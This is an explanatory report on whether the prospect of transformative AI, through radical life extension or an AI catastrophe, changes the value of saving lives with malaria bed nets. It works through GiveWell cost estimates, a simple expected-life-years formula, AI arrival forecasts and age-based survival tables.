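# Saving lives now so that people survive into a future with transformative AI

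## The argument and its background

Charities that prevent deaths usually measure the value of saving a life by the number of years the person would ordinarily have left. Since 2022 a handful of writers have argued that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could make that figure far too low, but it is far too high if those advances turn out badly.

If a mosquito net saves a five-year-old in a poor country from dying of malaria this year, an ordinary estimate is that it adds about 60 years of life. Now suppose that AI powerful enough to remake the economy and medicine arrives in ten years, when the child is 15. If new medicine then stops people from ageing and the child receives it, the child lives for several more centuries in health and prosperity. If the technology instead kills everyone, the net will have added only ten years. The value of donating to a malaria charity today therefore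 depends on how likely each future is and how much the extra centuries should count.

### What it costs to avert a death

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, more than 70% of them African children under five, according to World Health Organization figures in the footnotes to GiveWell's *Our Largest Grant To Date*. GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for the programmes that save or improve lives most cheaply and directs donors' money to them. Its standard report, *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), estimates that averting one death with nets costs roughly $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the place. In this report, averting a death means preventing it at the time it would have happened, though the person will still die later unless someone cures ageing.

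A net costs only about $4 to $6 to deliver. Averting a death costs far more because most children who receive a net would have survived without it, as the philosopher Peter Singer points out in a passage that GiveWell (2017) reprints. In GiveWell's estimate for Uganda, a million dollars puts about 45,000 additional children under five to sleep under nets, at $22.15 each, and a net gives about two years of effective protection. Without nets, malaria and associated causes would kill 0.64% of these children each year, and sleeping under a net cuts that rate by 51%. The result is a little under 300 deaths averted, at about $3,400 each, or one for every 150 or so children covered. GiveWell then makes further adjustments, which bring the final figure for Uganda to about $5,000 per death averted. The largest downward adjustment to the estimated benefit, 32%, allows for the chance that other funders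 would have paid for the nets anyway.

More recent estimates are similar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell sent in 2022–2024 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys the nets. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). That is about $4,100 per death averted. So $5,000 is a reasonable round figure for the cost of saving the child in the example.

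All of these figures are uncertain. In the Uganda estimate, GiveWell's middle range for the malaria death rate runs from 0.3% to 0.9%, which alone could change the answer by a factor of three. That is still small compared with the difference between ten years of life and several centuries.

### Why the benefit is an ordinary lifetime

The usual unit for the benefit is the life-year, one year of life for one person. According to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, people in global health have generally valued averting a death in proportion to the healthy years the person has left. Estimates of those years typically come from life tables, which show how long a person would live if today's death rates at each age stayed the same, so they don't account for a revolution in medicine or a disaster.

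GiveWell has moved away from counting years directly. It uses "moral weights", in which one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. In the version that GiveWell (2025) describes, averting a death is worth 84 units for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. A newborn has more years ahead than a five-year-old, so these weights cannot depend on remaining years alone. They are based on the views of GiveWell's staff, a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors.

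This makes it harder to bring AI into the estimate, because GiveWell's weight for the child contains no 60-year figure that could be replaced. Survey respondents were presumably picturing ordinary lives, though GiveWell concedes that it is hard to know what they took into account. The natural workaround is to treat 134 as the value of an ordinary remaining lifetime and scale it up or down. Spread over 60 years, it comes to about 2.2 units a year. That is close to the 2.3 units GiveWell assigns to averting a year of healthy life lost to disability, which it calculated by dividing its weights for people aged ten and over by their remaining years.

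GiveWell makes some allowance for upheaval by discounting benefits that arrive later, partly because of what its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) calls "possible fundamental changes that would render the program ineffective". This adjustment can only lower a benefit, and it has no counterpart for changes that would make a saved life longer or better. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of GiveWell's recommendations, wrote in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past". It offers $10–30 million for work that drops this assumption, including research on whether cost-effectiveness estimates should give health much more or less weight relative to income.

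### Transformative AI and longer lives

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The transition is the period when it arrives and has its first large effects, good or bad. People with short timelines think it will probably arrive within about ten years.

Radical life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. No such medicine exists. The hope is that AI will speed up the research. Coefficient Giving, for example, asks funders to prepare for a "compressed 21st century" in which many decades of biological progress happen in a few years. But it is referring to cures and treatments for a wide range of diseases, and doesn't mention an end to ageing. The strong form of the argument needs more than cures, because people who don't die young of disease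 still grow old.

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. If each year of research adds thirteen months, a person's expected death keeps moving further away, and people who live to see that point could benefit from treatments that nobody has yet invented. The argument therefore does not need a complete cure for ageing by any particular date.

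### The premises

For a person whose death a donor averts today, the argument runs:

1. The transition comes within the years the person would otherwise live.
2. The person is alive to meet it.
3. The transition goes well. There is no catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills everyone alive, and radical life extension becomes possible.
4. The person gets access to radical life extension.
5. The extra life counts morally.

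If all five hold, averting the death is worth more than standard estimates say, and perhaps many times more.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical forecasts, and evidence about AI progress, child mortality, the biology of ageing or the spread of new medicines can make each more or less likely. Premises 1 and 2 sound alike, but one can be true while the other is false. A transition in 2036 would fall well within the 60 years that the child can expect to live, yet the child could die of malaria or something else in 2028. Premise 5 is ethical, so forecasts can't settle it. Someone might hold that a person's three-hundredth year is worth less than their thirtieth, or ask why it matters that this particular child lives on if a rich future could contain any number of other happy people.

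The effect of a false premise depends on which premise it is. If the transition never comes, the child still gets about 60 years and the standard estimate is right. The same is roughly true if the child never gets the new medicine, although Coefficient Giving also describes futures in which AI closes off the industries through which poor countries have developed, which could make an ordinary lifetime harder. If the extra centuries count for nothing, the first 60 years still count. Ordinary life expectancy already includes the chance of dying early from other causes. A catastrophe, however, would take away years that the standard estimate includes. At $5,000 per death averted, a donor pays about $83 for each life-year in the ordinary case. The price rises to $500 if catastrophe comes after ten years, and falls to a little over $8 if the child lives another 600 years.

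The argument has force even if its premises are improbable. A one-in-ten chance of 600 extra years adds 60 years in expectation, as much as the whole ordinary estimate. This is also a good reason to be wary of the argument, since a guess about lifespans no human has ever had can outweigh everything GiveWell has measured about nets.

### Where the argument came from

The advice to stay alive until medicine improves is older than the current interest in AI. Its best-known version is *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), a health book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman. In the same year, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey published an essay on "escape velocity" in the journal *PLoS Biology*. Kurzweil and Grossman were telling readers how to look after their own health, not how to save strangers' lives.

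Adam Zerner's *How much should we value life?* (2021) is about the value of the reader's own life. It calculates that a 10% chance of living 100,000 years is worth 10,000 years in expectation, which is enough to make driving seem not worth the risk.

The argument was extended to charity as an objection to a different proposal. On 27 October 2022, OscarD (2022) posted that proposal, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum ("TAI" is transformative AI). GiveWell was then discounting future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some upheaval would prevent them. OscarD thought 1.4 points was far too low for anyone who took AI researchers' forecasts seriously. A higher rate would greatly lower the estimated value of programmes such as deworming, which raise incomes many years later.

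Another user, MichaelStJules, replied the same day that the opposite might be true for life-saving charities, since "a life saved might become more valuable" if AI improved the length or quality of the beneficiaries' lives. MichaelStJules would discount life-saving programmes only for the probability of extinction or global catastrophe, but expected income gains to be worth less if the recipients were going to benefit from AI anyway. MichaelStJules added that AI might save a person before the donation did, but thought this unlikely because GiveWell's programmes mostly act within a couple of years. OscarD, signing as Oscar Delaney, accepted these points and suggested that the best guess of life expectancy for someone alive today should perhaps be over 100 years, "and maybe far more". This exchange already contains most of the argument, including the idea that short timelines may make saving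 lives more valuable and raising incomes less valuable.

By May 2023 the forum user calebp had reached the argument by considering work that raises incomes. The note *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health* mainly argues for less excitement about deworming, but it adds that saving lives now is plausibly more valuable than before if the people saved might be "uploaded", or have their minds copied onto computers. calebp was not convinced that this mattered much to someone who cares only about total good, since such a world could easily duplicate people. That doubt bears on premise 5. A commenter questioned premise 4, objecting that AI would have to go well for poor people in developing countries in particular, and that earlier technological booms had "not lifted all boats equally".

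In a short post on the same forum, Cleo Nardo uses the idea to argue that donors should choose life-saving programmes over ones that raise welfare, unless they expect superhuman AI to be a very long way off. Nardo backs this with a small mathematical model and says its numbers are made up.

### Giving sooner, and hastening AI

This argument is different from the claim that donors should give sooner because there will be less need later, though the two are easily confused. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* urged funders who focus on present-day problems to be ready to spend all their money quickly if they got warning that artificial general intelligence ("AGI") was close. Coefficient Giving, a major funder, now acts partly on this reasoning. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1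 billion, mainly because it expects much more philanthropic money in future years. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives as a secondary reason that transformative AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving.

That is a claim about when to spend a fixed sum. It applies equally to cash transfers and bed nets, and a donor who is certain nobody will ever live past 120 can accept it. The argument from longer lives concerns how much good a donor does by averting a death, and it favours nets over cash even if both donations are made on the same day.

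Others argue that because about 150,000 people die every day, bringing transformative AI forward saves lives. A donor who pays for bed nets takes the date and danger of the transition as given and tries to help one more child survive until then, whereas hastening AI changes the date for everyone and may also change the danger. Someone could accept all five premises and still want AI to arrive later, because a slower transition might be more likely to go well.

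## A formula for the value of a death averted today

The first four premises can be combined into a short formula for the number of years of life a donor adds by averting a death. The formula is this report's own simplification, and none of the writers who proposed the argument stated it in this form. It counts every year equally, so it leaves out premise 5, which concerns how much the extra years matter.

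### Building the formula

Without transformative AI, averting a death is worth E + sR years of life, where E is the years the person can expect to live before the date on which the transition would have come, s is the chance of being alive on that date, and R is the further years an ordinary life would then hold. For the five-year-old with a transition ten years away, E is 10 and R is 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore the chance that the child dies of something else before turning 15 and set s to 1, which gives the usual total of 60 years.

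Now suppose the transition comes and ends in catastrophe with probability d. The child will already have lived the ten years before it, so a catastrophe would not affect those years. But the child gets the later years only if there is no catastrophe, so their expected number is multiplied by 1 − d, and the value becomes E + s(1 − d)R. This is 50 years if d is 0.2 and 20 years if d is 0.8. If AI brought danger and no better medicine, averting a death would always be worth less than the standard estimate.

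Radical life extension enters last. Let a be the access chance, meaning the probability that this particular child receives it if the transition goes well, and let X be the further years the child then lives. A child who doesn't receive it still gets R. The average over the two possibilities is aX + (1 − a)R, which takes the place of R:

V = E + s(1 − d)[aX + (1 − a)R]

The access chance, a, is the chance that the medicine exists and the child gets it. Someone who gives each of these a 70% chance should set a to about 0.5. The example uses that figure and sets X to 1,000. Both are round numbers to show how the formula works, not forecasts.

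With these inputs, surviving the transition is worth 525 years on average, which is half of 1,000 plus half of 50. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2, V is 10 + 0.8 × 525, or 430 years. If it is 0.8, V is 10 + 0.2 × 525, or 115 years. Even with an 80% chance that everyone dies when the child is 15, averting the death is worth nearly twice the standard 60 years. At $5,000 per death averted, a life-year costs about $12 in the optimistic case and $43 in the pessimistic one, compared with $83 without AI.

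Almost all of this value comes from the product (1 − d) × a × X, the length of the long life multiplied by the chance of getting it. This product accounts for 400 of the 430 years and 100 of the 115. The result therefore depends mainly on d, a and X. Cutting the access chance from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the pessimistic figure from 115 years to 39, below 60. The break-even risk, the value of d at which V is exactly 60, also depends on a and X.

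The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the closest existing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where superintelligence means, roughly, AI far more capable than people. Like the formula in this section, it adds the years a person lives before the AI arrives to the product of three terms: the chance of being alive at that point, the chance of no catastrophe, and the years of life afterwards. Bostrom assumes that an average living person has 40 years left and a 2.5% risk of dying each year, and that everyone who survives the AI's arrival lives another 1,400 years. If the AI arrives in ten years with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the model gives about 880 expected years of life.

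In the notation above, Bostrom's E is 8.8, his s is 0.78 because some people die while they wait, and his a is 1 because he assumes everyone benefits. Setting a at 1 is generous for a child in a country where malaria still kills. Bostrom's question is when people should launch superintelligence, but a donor buying nets has no say in that and has to take d as given.

### Mean and median

A value of 115 years does not mean that the child will probably live longer than usual. In the example, things can turn out in only three ways:

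| Outcome | Years gained | Chance if d = 0.2 | Chance if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| No catastrophe, no life extension | 60 | 40% | 10% |
| No catastrophe, life extension | 1,010 | 40% | 10% |
| **Mean** | | **430** | **115** |
| **Median** | | **60** | **10** |

The mean is the sum of each number of years multiplied by its probability. When d is 0.8, catastrophe contributes 8 years, an ordinary life 6 and a very long one 101, for a mean of 115. The median is the middle outcome when 100 equally likely futures are ordered from shortest to longest. The child gets ten years in 80 of them, so the median is 10. In a world without AI, both the mean and the median are 60, so the mean has nearly doubled while the median has fallen by 50 years.

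Both statements are true because the median doesn't depend on how long the longest lives are. If X were 100,000 years, the median would still be 10, but the mean would rise to about 10,000. Optimism about avoiding catastrophe doesn't raise the median much either. With d at 0.2, the median is still 60, although the mean is seven times as high. The median would exceed 60 only if the child had a better-than-even chance of getting the medicine.

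The point comes from an exchange under Nardo's post. Nardo's model has no term for catastrophe, so if superhuman AI arrives, the child lives to 1,000. A commenter objected that this assumes AI will lengthen lives on average. The commenter expected AI to kill everyone in most futures and extend life enormously in some. That would lower the median lifespan but might raise the mean, and the commenter was "not sure what to make of that". Nardo replied that the argument would still be persuasive with an 80% chance of extinction, 10% of extreme longevity and 10% of business as usual. The right-hand column of the table uses the same odds.

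Charity evaluations normally use the mean benefit, because the median can be zero even when an intervention is valuable. For example, most children who sleep under a bed net would have survived without it, so the median gain from nets is zero years of life.

A programme that covers 45,000 children can count on averting close to the average number of deaths, because each child's risk of dying is largely independent of the others', but a catastrophe would strike all of them or none. If a donor averts 100 deaths when d is 0.8, there is an 80% chance that all 100 children get only ten years, rather than a guarantee of 80 short lives and ten very long ones. That matters to a donor who wants to be fairly sure of doing a lot of good, but not to one who cares only about expected years.

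Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. This reluctance may justify giving very long lives less weight. It doesn't count against providing a bed net to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, because every outcome in the table is better for the child than that death.

### Competing risks

Economists and demographers have long dealt with a milder version of this problem. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, traces the subject to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who studied how a population's mortality would change if smallpox disappeared. People who escape smallpox later die of something else, so the benefit depends on how soon that happens.

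If death rates stay constant throughout life, life expectancy is one divided by the sum of the annual death rates from all causes, so eliminating one cause adds more years when the other causes kill fewer people. If malaria kills 1% of people a year and everything else kills 2%, eliminating malaria raises life expectancy from about 33 years to 50, a gain of 17. If everything else kills only 1%, life expectancy rises from 50 years to 100, a gain of 50. If everything else kills 4%, it rises from 20 years to 25, a gain of five.

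Transformative AI could raise or lower the value of averting a death today. Catastrophe would be a new cause of death, while radical life extension would reduce deaths from ageing, the biggest existing cause. Life extension would also increase the number of years lost in a catastrophe. In the example, each percentage point of catastrophe risk takes away 5.25 years, but without life extension it would take away only half a year, because the child would have fewer years to lose.

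Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, put this into a general model and estimated the effect for the United States. They value a medical advance by what people would be willing to pay for it. In their example, progress against cancer is worth little to someone certain to die of a heart attack first. To find how much one advance raises the value of another, they multiply the value of a year of life at each future age by the (discounted) chance of living that long and by the proportional boost that each advance gives to that chance, then add up the results over all future ages. In normal circumstances none of these factors is negative, so the two advances make each other more valuable.

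They found that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further health progress by about 18%. For a further 10% cut in deaths from all causes, the increase was $3.3 trillion. The value rose partly because people could expect to live longer and would pay more for progress, and partly because more people were alive to benefit.

However, the effect made up 22% of the value of progress against heart disease but only 9% for infectious diseases and 7% for homicide, which tend to kill people younger. Better survival at 70 probably added little to the value of saving someone at 20 because it meant only a few more years in the distant future, which Murphy and Topel discount. So their work supports the direction of the effect in the argument about AI, but not its size. Going from 60 years to 430 requires an effect far larger than any in their data, and the extra size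 comes entirely from the guess about X.

Preventing one cause of death may also change how people guard against others. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that evaluators may significantly underestimate the value of programmes such as malaria prevention if they look only at the target disease. An earlier working paper by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997), starts from the fact that "an individual cannot die twice". A family has little reason to protect a baby from one danger if another is likely to kill the baby anyway. Once a vaccine removes the other danger, protecting the baby from the first is more worthwhile. Using data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization, the working paper reports evidence of such spillovers between causes of death that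 are linked by behaviour but not biomedically.

Chang finds the idea plausible but shows that it can fail. Spending on prevention leaves a household less money for living well, so unless the gain in survival is large enough, people may respond to cheaper protection against one disease by spending less on protection against another. This is a problem for claims about behaviour but not for the formula, which relies only on the arithmetic of survival and so holds whether or not families change their behaviour.

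### What the formula leaves out

The formula places the transition at a single moment. Bostrom makes the same simplification, though he grants that AI may arrive through a continuous series of advances. In a gradual transition, new treatments and new dangers might arrive in stages, blurring the line between the child's years before and after it. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time such AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. AI could help spread bioweapons or set off a major war, while most new medicines would still need clinical trials and then time to reach people around the world. If he is right, both E and s could be lower than today's death rates suggest.

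The formula also has no separate term for a disaster that kills only part of humanity. One way to include such a disaster is to read d as the child's own chance of dying in the transition. Bostrom similarly allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. For a child at average risk, V is then the same whether there is a 20% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that one person in five dies, though the two cases are very different for the world.

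Because nobody knows the arrival date, an estimator should calculate V for each possible date and then average the results, giving likelier dates more weight. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 90, and d is 0.2. V is 430 years for the earlier date but only 60 for the later one, which comes too late for a child who lives to 65. The correct figure is the average of the two, 245 years. Putting the average date of 50 years into the formula would wrongly give 454.

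Because V counts years of life, it can't fall below E, and averting a death can never count as harmful. Yet the transition might leave people alive in misery that they can't escape. If five of the 80 percentage points assigned to catastrophe in the pessimistic case went instead to a future where the child lives another 1,000 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, V would fall from 115 to 65. A bad period alone would not make a life worse than death, since, as Murphy and Topel point out, a person can have reason to live through years of negative value if their prospects afterward are good enough.

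The inputs also depend on each other. In Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe, d, falls as safety research continues, so it is higher if transformative AI arrives earlier. Someone who shortens their timelines without raising d is probably making the estimate too optimistic.

The link between a and X can matter even more, because the formula multiplies them. Suppose two futures are equally likely, both with d at 0.8. In one, modest treatments reach nearly everyone, so a is 0.9 and X is 100. In the other, much more powerful treatments reach only a few people, so a is 0.1 and X is 1,900. The averages are still 0.5 and 1,000, for which the formula gave 115 years. But averting a death is worth 29 years in the first future and 57 in the second, an average of 43, which is less than the 60 years it would be worth without AI. If the powerful treatments reached nearly everyone and the modest ones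 only a few, the averages of a and X would be the same, but the average value would be 187 years.

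## The chance that a person saved today is alive when transformative AI arrives

A person saved this year can benefit from the transition only if they live to see it. In the formula, s is the chance that they do. Setting s to 1 is nearly right for a five-year-old if the transition is ten years away, but badly wrong for older people and later dates. A better estimate needs a life table and a forecast of when the transition will come.

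### When AI might arrive

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

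Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Since their forecasts shifted so much in that time, they could shift again, in either direction.

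Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar. He gave a 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI is closer to what a revolution in medicine would need. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

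About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, the median answer was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. To count as general AI, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to tell the system from a person. On separate Metaculus questions, forecasters expect a weaker form of general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding these two medians gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. The forecasts may be inconsistent because different people answer each question.

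Several writers think the November forecasts went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings cover only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that outperforms experts in every field might take much longer, because someone has to collect data in those fields. Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as informal staff polls suggest. If each researcher worked seven times faster, the company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

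*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolations from the benchmarks suggest AI can reliably complete tasks 33 to 41 times as long as those it completes inside the two companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is between the two camps, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028.

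People with shorter timelines have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, though their forecasts of "six months" were fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months. However, 18 months of progress on computer tasks is limited evidence about when AI will change medicine or the economy.

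None of these forecasts is for the transition itself. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates the arrival of superintelligence from the speed at which it changes the world, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Anyone who puts one of these dates straight into the formula assumes that the large effects follow almost immediately.

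### Survival by age

The calculations in this section use round annual death rates: 0.3% from age 5 to 24, 0.5% from 25 to 39, 0.8% from 40 to 49, 1.5% from 50 to 59, 3% from 60 to 69, 6% from 70 to 79 and 15% from 80 onwards. These are meant to resemble the rates in a low-income African country but don't come from any country's life table. A real estimate should instead use the United Nations or World Health Organization life table for the country where the money will go. With the rates used here, a five-year-old can expect to live another 60 years, a 40-year-old another 31 and a 70-year-old another 11.

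The value of s for a given date is the product of the chances of surviving each year until then. For the five-year-old over ten years, that is 0.997 to the tenth power, or 97%.

| Age today | Alive in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 84% |
| 40 | 96% | 92% | 79% | 32% |
| 70 | 73% | 54% | 11% | under 1% |

Like V, s should be averaged over the possible dates. The Metaculus forecast for general AI divides the future into four equally likely periods. We can represent these by arrival in 1, 3, 7 and 25 years, though the last figure is a guess because the final period could be very long. The chances that the child is alive at those dates are 99.7%, 99%, 98% and 92%, which average 97%. The same calculation gives 90% for the 40-year-old and 62% for the 70-year-old.

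A delay of several years would lower the child's s by a percentage point or two, so it hardly matters for the child whether Lifland and colleagues or their critics are right about 2027.

### Whether a saved child has ordinary prospects

Life tables describe average people, but a child who would have died without a bed net may be poorer, sicker or more exposed to mosquitoes than average. If so, the child may die of something else soon afterwards, or need saving again the next year.

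GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) examines whether the same people are saved repeatedly by bed nets, vitamin A supplements and seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive medicine each year. In its model of chemoprevention, GiveWell assumes that 0.5% of children under five would die of malaria each year without the medicine and that the medicine halves this rate. Among a million children, that is 2,500 deaths averted a year, or 12,500 over five years. GiveWell counts these as 12,500 different children who then have average life expectancy.

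In the worst case, the programme saves the same 2,500 children every year, and the true total is 80% lower. That would badly weaken the argument about AI, because a donor would have paid for 12,500 averted deaths but only 2,500 extra children would live into the future, as if s were 0.2.

GiveWell's best guess is a much smaller reduction, for two reasons. First, malaria deaths are concentrated in the first years of life. In the revised model, the annual risk without treatment falls from 1.13% in the first year to 0.74% in the second and 0.10% in the fifth, so children who survive the most dangerous period are less likely to need saving again. Second, the children at greatest risk change somewhat from year to year, as malaria flares up in different places and clinics run out of supplies at different times. GiveWell guesses that the programme had already saved 20% of the second year's survivors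 in the first year. Carrying such an overlap forward gives 11,131 lives saved over five years, 11% below the original figure. With a 40% overlap, the reduction is 22%.

The overlap is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody can identify the children whom a programme saved. GiveWell uses children leaving hospital after severe malaria or anaemia as a stand-in, and some of the results are alarming. It cites Kwambai and colleagues (2023), who found that 9.3% of under-fives hospitalised with severe anaemia in Kenya died within a year of going home. That is nearly 30 times GiveWell's figure for young children in general. But these children had already been seriously ill, whereas a net may prevent the illness. Even if the child in the example faced a 9.3% risk for one year and ordinary risks after that, the chance of being alive in ten years would be 88%.

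Longer follow-ups are more reassuring. GiveWell found six papers that tracked children for more than six years after they received nets early in life, including one with 22 years of follow-up. In all six, the early survival benefit lasted into late childhood or early adulthood, though the samples were small and the designs weren't randomised.

A donor can allow for repeated saving by raising the cost of a death averted from $5,000 to about $5,600, or by lowering s by about a tenth, but shouldn't do both. GiveWell has ethical doubts about also adjusting for differences in life expectancy among children of the same age, since the same reasoning could make saving a child in Sweden worth more than saving one in Burkina Faso. Estimating s from a national life table raises the same problem. The effect is small for young children if transformative AI arrives soon, because most of them will live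 another ten years even in very poor countries.

### How the date changes the value

The next table applies the formula to these survival chances. As before, the access chance is 0.5, and people who receive radical life extension live another 1,000 years. The risk of catastrophe is 20%. E and R come from the same death rates, so the child's figure for a transition in ten years is 418 life-years instead of the earlier 430.

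| Age today | No AI | AI in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 421 | 418 | 412 | 382 |
| 40 | 31 | 400 | 387 | 341 | 156 |
| 70 | 11 | 300 | 224 | 53 | 12 |

Bringing the transition forward from 40 years away to ten raises the value of saving the child by only 9%, but it multiplies the value of saving the 70-year-old by 18. Nearly all of the child's gain over the ordinary 60 years comes from the assumption that the transition happens within the child's lifetime. Someone who expects it in the 2060s therefore has almost as much reason to value the child's life highly as someone who expects it in the 2030s.

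If catastrophe is likely, an earlier transition makes saving the child less valuable. With the risk at 80%, averting the child's death is worth 124 life-years if the transition is 40 years away but 112 if it is ten years away. The child is slightly more likely to live until the earlier date, but that doesn't make up for losing about 27 years of ordinary life before the danger comes. The 70-year-old has few such years to lose, and averting their death is still worth much more with the earlier date, at 62 life-years rather than 11.

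An earlier transition may also be more dangerous. Suppose a transition 40 years away carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Having it in ten years instead improves the child's prospects only if the risk is then below about 27%, while it improves the 70-year-old's at any risk up to about 98%. Short timelines therefore generally make saving old people's lives more valuable, but they make little difference to the value of saving young children and can easily reduce it.

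### The delays before and after AI arrives

Donations avert deaths after a delay, because a charity has to buy and deliver the nets, which then work for about two years. If a donation averts a death two years later, the child in the example has to survive eight years until the transition instead of ten, which barely changes the result.

The delay matters more if timelines are very short. Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a one-in-four chance of arriving before late March 2028, when nets bought with a donation today might still have most of their useful life left. If AI killed everyone then, the donation would have achieved very little.

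If AI went well instead, it might save the child without the net, though forecasters don't expect infectious disease to disappear so quickly. Their median forecast on Metaculus is that five years after AGI, infectious disease will kill about 71 people per 100,000 a year, or roughly six million a year with the population they expect. Only 14 people had answered the disease question, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that nets would still be useful for some time after AGI arrived.

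After transformative AI arrives, there will be a further delay before the first treatments that greatly extend life, though the formula gives both the same date. The length of this delay depends on how fast medicine progresses. The formula should therefore use survival until AI arrives when estimating what a catastrophe would take away, and survival until the treatments arrive when estimating who lives to receive them.

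Suppose AI arrives in ten years and the treatments ten years after that. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the child's figure falls only from 418 life-years to 411, but the 70-year-old's falls from 224 to 52, because that person would have to live to 90 to receive them. Adding ten years to each of the four Metaculus dates has a similar effect, lowering the child's chance of living to see the treatments from 97% to 94% and the 70-year-old's from 62% to 24%.

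### Which lives to save

Judged only by remaining life expectancy, saving the five-year-old is worth nearly twice as much as saving the 40-year-old and more than five times as much as saving the 70-year-old. If nearly all of the value comes from living to see the transition, these gaps should narrow when the transition is close, because most people of any age will live that long.

The following table shows the most a donor could pay to avert an older person's death and still get as many life-years per dollar as by saving the child for $5,000. Both AI columns use a 20% risk of catastrophe.

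| Age today | No AI | AI and treatments in 10 years | AI in 10 years, treatments in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,600 | $4,600 | $4,100 |
| 70 | $900 | $2,700 | $600 |

Even with the ten-year delay, 40-year-olds should get more weight than in a standard estimate, but 70-year-olds should get less. A late transition lowers the priority of 70-year-olds further. If it comes in 40 years and treatments are available immediately, saving the child is worth about 31 times as much as saving the 70-year-old.

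These figures also favour older people by giving everyone who receives treatment the same 1,000 years. A medicine that slowed ageing without reversing it would do much less for someone already 80. A donor who accepts the argument therefore has good reason to look at programmes for adults in their thirties and forties, but should be more cautious about prioritising the elderly.

Short timelines also improve the case for treatments that only postpone death. A commenter on Tristan Cook's post about AGI timelines and spending suggested looking for ways to keep people alive just until an aligned superintelligence appears. The examples were HIV therapy that is too expensive to fund for a lifetime but worth funding for a year, and much cheaper mosquito nets that last only a year. The commenter had not worked out the costs and called the idea speculative.

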